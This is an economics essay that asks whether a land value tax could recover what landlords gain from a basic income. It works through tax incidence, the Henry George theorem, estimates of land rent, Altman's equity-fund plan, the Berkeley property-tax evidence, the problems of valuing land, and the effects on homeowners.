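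These changes are slow. Tall heavy-timber buildings took more than a decade to enter the model code on which American states base their rules. Some states still use versions from 2012 or 2015, and unions have opposed cheaper methods that need less labour. Even if robots can build houses within ten years, many cities may not yet allow them to build enough.

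## Whether a land tax could recover what landlords gain

If a basic income raises land values, a tax on those values would recover part of the money. Henry George's followers have long wanted to fund payments to citizens this way. This works only if landlords can't add the tax to the rent.

### Why landlords cannot pass on a tax on land

A land value tax is a yearly charge on what a site would be worth with nothing built on it. Of the $1,500 monthly rent on the flat, $600 comes from the location. If the government charges the landlord $300 a month for the land, she can't pass the tax on by raising the rent to $1,800. She was already charging as much as tenants would pay, and the tax doesn't raise their incomes or reduce the number of homes. Leaving the flat empty doesn't help, because she owes the tax whatever she does with the site. The tenant still pays $1,500, and the landlord's income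 from the location falls to $300. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, conclude that a land tax changes only how landlords and the government divide the rent.

The argument still holds when sellers have some market power. The village pharmacy in the earlier example would still charge $6 a pack if it owed a fixed yearly fee, because the fee would not change which price earned it the most.

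A tax on buildings would raise rents, because builders would start fewer projects until rents were high enough to cover the tax. A land tax either lowers rents or leaves them unchanged, because building on a plot doesn't raise the tax. The owner of a city-centre car park owes as much as the owner of an apartment block on an equally valuable plot next door. In a model of Germany, Barbosa and Skipka (2021) find that introducing a land value tax increases investment in housing and lowers rents.

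The landlord's loss shows up in the price of the land. If investors expect no growth in rents:

**price of land = yearly land rent / (required return + tax rate)**

**share of land rent collected = tax rate / (required return + tax rate)**

The location in the example brings in $7,200 a year. If investors want a return of 5 percent, the land is worth $144,000. A yearly tax of 5 percent of the land's price would halve that price to $72,000 and raise $3,600, or half the rent. A 20 percent tax would collect four-fifths of the rent. No rate can collect more than the whole rent, because a tax that took all of it would leave the land worth nothing.

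### How much of a payment would come back

The recovery is the share of the payment that landlords capture multiplied by the share of land rent that the tax collects. Suppose landlords capture 20 cents of each dollar, which is within the range estimated earlier for tight housing markets, and that all of it is land rent. For a payment of $12,000 a year:

| Yearly tax on land value | Share of land rent collected | Returned to the treasury | Share of payment |
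|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 10% | $240 | 2% |
| 2.5% | 33% | $800 | 7% |
| 5.55% | 53% | $1,260 | 11% |
| The whole rent | 100% | $2,400 | 20% |

Kumhof and colleagues put the current US rate at about 0.55 percent, so only the first row is self-financing. The other rows require a new tax. That tax would also collect rent that landlords were receiving before the basic income, so it would provide funding beyond what it recovers from their gains.

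A land tax cannot recover more of a basic income than landlords capture through higher rents. The government could recover the full payment only if landlords captured all of it and the tax took all of their gain. The payment would then cost the government nothing, but tenants would be no better off. A land tax is therefore more useful as insurance than as a way to make the payment free. The government gets more back if landlords capture a lot, and tenants keep the money if landlords capture little. The tax doesn't lower rents, so tenants benefit from the recovered money only if the government spends it on them.

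Other taxes would reduce the amount a land tax could recover. In the three-household example, a flat income tax cut the landlords' gain by four-fifths, which would reduce the $1,260 in the table to about $250. In the New York model, local taxes made rents fall, so a land tax there would raise less than it would have before the payment.

### The Henry George theorem

A result in urban economics suggests that a land tax might recover much more. Arnott and Stiglitz (1979), in *Aggregate Land Rents, Expenditure on Public Goods, and Optimal City Size*, examine how generally a city's land rent equals its spending on public goods. Where the two are equal, a tax that takes all the land rent is the only tax the city needs, so economists call this result the Henry George theorem.

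Their simplest city is a circle in which everyone has a plot of the same size and travels to the centre. The city provides a pure public good, such as a flood barrier, which costs the same however many people use it. More residents spread the cost of the barrier, but the city grows outwards, so people travel further on average. Those who live near the centre save on travel, and competition for their plots turns the saving into land rent. Total land rent in this city is half of total travel costs.

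Suppose the barrier costs $10 million a year and the average resident's yearly travel cost is $20 times the square root of the population:

| Residents | Barrier, per resident | Travel, per resident | Total, per resident | City's land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,100 | $1,235 | $1,800 | $3,035 | $7.3 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $10.0 million |
| 12,100 | $826 | $2,200 | $3,026 | $13.3 million |

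The cheapest city size is 10,000 residents, where land rent exactly covers the cost of the barrier. Rent falls short of that cost in a smaller city and exceeds it in a larger one.

Arnott and Stiglitz show that the theorem covers far more than circular cities, but it still needs several conditions:

- The city must have its best size, which competition between cities does not always bring about.
- Residents must share the public good without crowding one another. If they also slow each other down on the roads, the city has to add the revenue from an ideal congestion charge to the land rent.
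- Land at the city's edge must be worth the same all the way round. Otherwise nobody can say how much of the rent inside the city comes from its location.
- The country must have enough people to fill many cities of the best size.
- The government must be able to redistribute money without distorting people's choices. If it can't, residents may disagree about the best size. In one example, people near the centre are best off when public spending is 60 percent of land rent, and people further out when it is 140 percent.

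Fu (2025) extends the theorem to cities that change over time, where the two sides match in present value instead of year by year.

None of this shows that a cash payment pays for itself. The barrier costs the same for 8,100 people as for 12,100, so each newcomer lowers everyone else's share, whereas a basic income costs another $12,000 for each newcomer. A basic income paid nationwide also gives nobody a reason to choose one city over another. If every resident in the example receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 in tax to fund it, the two cancel out. The best size is still 10,000 and the land rent is still $10 million, all of which is needed to pay for the barrier. Only the oversized city has anything left for a dividend, and its surplus of $3.3 million comes to about $270 a resident.

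### Total land rent and the cost of the payment

A government could still decide to spend land rent on a dividend and pay for its public goods in other ways. It is hard to say whether there is enough rent, because estimates differ widely. Larson (2015), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, wrote that no current and complete estimate of the value of American land existed, and estimated it at $23 trillion for 2009. A later US government dataset, *Data release for accounting for land in the United States*, puts the value of private land in the 48 contiguous states at about $35.5 trillion in 2016. Kumhof and colleagues cite older American studies that put land rent at about 20 percent of GDP, and Australian studies that put it at 20 to 32 percent.

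To turn a land value into a yearly rent, the table again assumes a 5 percent return. The last column gives the share of all land rent that the government would have to take to cover the yardstick payment of 11 percent of GDP:

| Estimate | Land rent, % of GDP | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| US land worth $23 trillion (2009) | 8% | more than all of it |
| US land worth $35.5 trillion (2016) | 9% | more than all of it |
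| Older US studies | 20% | 55% |
| Highest Australian estimate (2005) | 32% | 34% |

The 5 percent return could be too high, because buyers who expect land prices to rise will accept a lower rent now. At 3 percent, the $35.5 trillion would yield less than 6 percent of GDP. But Kumhof and colleagues argue that official sources undercount land badly. American accounts have shown rent as only about 1 percent of national income, partly because they record much of the income from land as profit or interest. In a paper for the Lincoln Institute, a land policy research organisation, Barker puts land rent in large cities at 15 to 27 percent of personal income.

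On the $35.5 trillion estimate, a 50 percent tax on land rent would raise about 4.5 percent of GDP, or $4,900 a year for each American adult. That is well short of $12,000, but unlike the wage taxes in the earlier models, a land tax would not discourage work or building. A dividend from land rent would also keep up with housing costs better than a payment linked to consumer prices.

The revenue could also be used to cut other taxes instead of paying a dividend. Kumhof and colleagues simulate raising the land tax from 0.55 to 5.55 percent over twenty years and cutting taxes on income from capital by 28 percentage points and on wages by 10. Output ends up nearly 15 percent higher in their simulation. The gain comes from replacing taxes that reduce output with one that does not, so a government that spent the revenue on payments would lose most of that gain.

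### Altman's plan to tax companies and land

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed an "American Equity Fund". Companies above a certain size would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and landowners would pay it, in dollars, 2.5 percent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the shares and the dollars to every citizen over 18.

Altman started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of private land. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the taxes would lower their value by 15 percent, which leaves $136 trillion. The 2.5 percent tax on that amount raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Land provides roughly $5,100 of this and companies $8,400.

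The 15 percent fall is optimistic, at least for land. By the formula above, a permanent 2.5 percent tax lowers land prices by a third if investors want a 5 percent return. Land would then provide about $4,000 per adult instead of $5,100. Prices would fall by only 15 percent if investors wanted a return of about 14 percent from rent alone.

This is a funded payment, but Altman's reason for taxing land applies directly to landlords' gains. He expected AI to push up the price of land, "one of the few truly finite assets", and argued that the public should share in gains that landowners had not earned. He foresaw some of the difficulties, including that companies might move abroad or pay out money to shareholders instead of investing it. The full tax rates would apply only once GDP had grown by 50 percent.

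Later plans of this kind focus on AI companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund seeded with donated company shares, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would require companies to contribute to such a fund. As described there, neither fund would draw on land, so neither would recover anything from landlords.

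### Why tenants pay part of the property tax

Measured results seem to contradict the argument that landlords can't pass on a land tax. *Property Tax Pass-Through to Renters* (Baker 2025), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, studies Berkeley, California. A 1978 state law limits increases in a property's taxable value to 2 percent a year until the property is sold, when the taxable value resets to the sale price. Similar buildings on the same street can therefore owe very different amounts. One apartment building's yearly tax rose from $9,400 to $95,000 when it was sold in 2017.

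Baker compared new tenants' rents in buildings that had been sold with those in similar nearby buildings that had not. Landlords raised rents by 50 to 89 cents for each extra dollar of tax. The result held when Baker accounted for renovations and changes to a bigger landlord, either of which could explain part of the increase.

Unlike a land tax, this tax covers the building as well as the site. That doesn't explain the Berkeley result, because a landlord still shouldn't be able to charge more than a neighbour who owes less tax. Baker attributes the result to long-standing owners who stop following the market. Their tax bills don't reflect what their properties are worth now, so they charge less than they could. A new owner with a large bill checks the market rent and raises the rent to that level.

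If Baker is right, Berkeley landlords were raising rents to the market level, not above it. A uniform land tax with yearly valuations could still hurt some tenants, because the valuations would show every undercharging landlord what the site was worth. Baker expects that replacing California's system with a tax on market values would raise rents, and that the extra revenue could pay for help to poor tenants.

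Other estimates range widely. Baker cites a study of the Boston area that found tenants paid 9 to 16 cents for each dollar of tax, and research on New York by Watson and Ziv that found they paid 75 to 130 cents when taxes changed for particular buildings. These were all taxes on whole properties, so the estimates show how a government might get a land tax wrong, but provide little evidence about a tax on land alone.

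### Valuing the land

To tax land alone, a government has to estimate what each site would be worth if it were empty. Widerquist thinks this is easy because economists can compare vacant lots with built properties in the same neighbourhood, but dense districts have few vacant lots. The usual alternative is to subtract the cost of the building from the price of the property. Kumhof and colleagues note that this sometimes produced negative land values, and that the United States and Denmark stopped publishing their estimates for that reason. Britain passed a tax on increases in land value in 1910 and abandoned it in 1920, before it had finished valuing the country's land.

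South Korea shows that a government can value land plot by plot. Each year, more than 1,000 appraisers value about 500,000 plots, and officials use those values to calculate the rest. However, sales suggest that land is worth 25 to 40 percent more than the official figures. *California Is Chasing Wealth That Has Feet*, in the newsletter Progress and Poverty, describes a plot-by-plot estimate by the Center for Land Economics that valued California's land at $8.14 trillion. Two other methods gave the Center similar totals. That supports the overall figure, but owners will dispute the values of their individual plots.

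Valuation mistakes matter more at high tax rates. If the government aims to take half of a site's rent and overvalues the site by a fifth, it takes 60 percent. If it aims to take 90 percent, the same mistake raises the tax to 108 percent of the rent, and the owner would do better to give the land away. This is a practical reason not to try the full taxation that the Henry George theorem assumes. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022), in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, add a reason based on fairness, which is that the best tax may take less than the whole rent if people whom society particularly wants to help own a lot of land. Altman accepted that valuing land separately might prove too difficult and suggested taxing land and buildings together at a lower rate, which would bring back the problem with taxing buildings.

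### Homeowners

People who own land when a land tax begins lose the most. Suppose a family has just bought a home for $200,000, including $120,000 for the land, with a $160,000 mortgage. A 5 percent tax halves the value of the land, so the home is now worth $140,000 and the family owes $20,000 more than that. Later buyers lose nothing, because the lower price makes up for the tax. Kumhof and colleagues therefore recommend introducing the tax slowly, with relief for people who don't have the cash to pay it.

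The dividend would be larger than the tax for many homeowners. In the calculation above, a couple would receive $9,800 a year from a tax that took half of all land rent. They would gain if their land had been worth less than about $390,000 before the tax, and lose if it had been worth more.

Voters may not accept that bargain. In October 2026, according to the Lincoln Institute's *Property Tax* pages, several American states were about to vote on measures that would mostly cut what local governments can collect from homeowners. A government that wanted a land tax would face pressure to exempt people's own homes.

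Gaitan, Lessman and Edenhofer (2021), in *Rent taxation, inequality and the cost of housing*, model what such an exemption does. Their version of Germany has 10 percent landlords, 35 percent owner-occupiers and 55 percent tenants, and the government shares any extra revenue equally among them. At present landlords pay tax on the income from land they let, while nobody pays tax on the benefit of living on their own land. Gaitan and colleagues change these rules in turn:

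| Change to the tax on land income | Tenants | Owner-occupiers | Landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double it from 24% to 48%, own homes exempt | lose | gain | lose |
| Keep it at 24%, but include own homes | gain | lose | lose |
| Double it to 48% and include own homes | gain more | lose more | lose more |

If the tax exempts land that landlords live on, they let less land and use more of it themselves. Tenants then pay more for the land that remains, and their equal share of the revenue doesn't make up for the increase. If the tax covers every plot, landlords can't avoid it by changing how they use their land, and doubling the tax rate leaves land rents unchanged. Exempting owner-occupied land is the concession most likely to win homeowners' votes, but it would let landlords pass part of the tax on to tenants.
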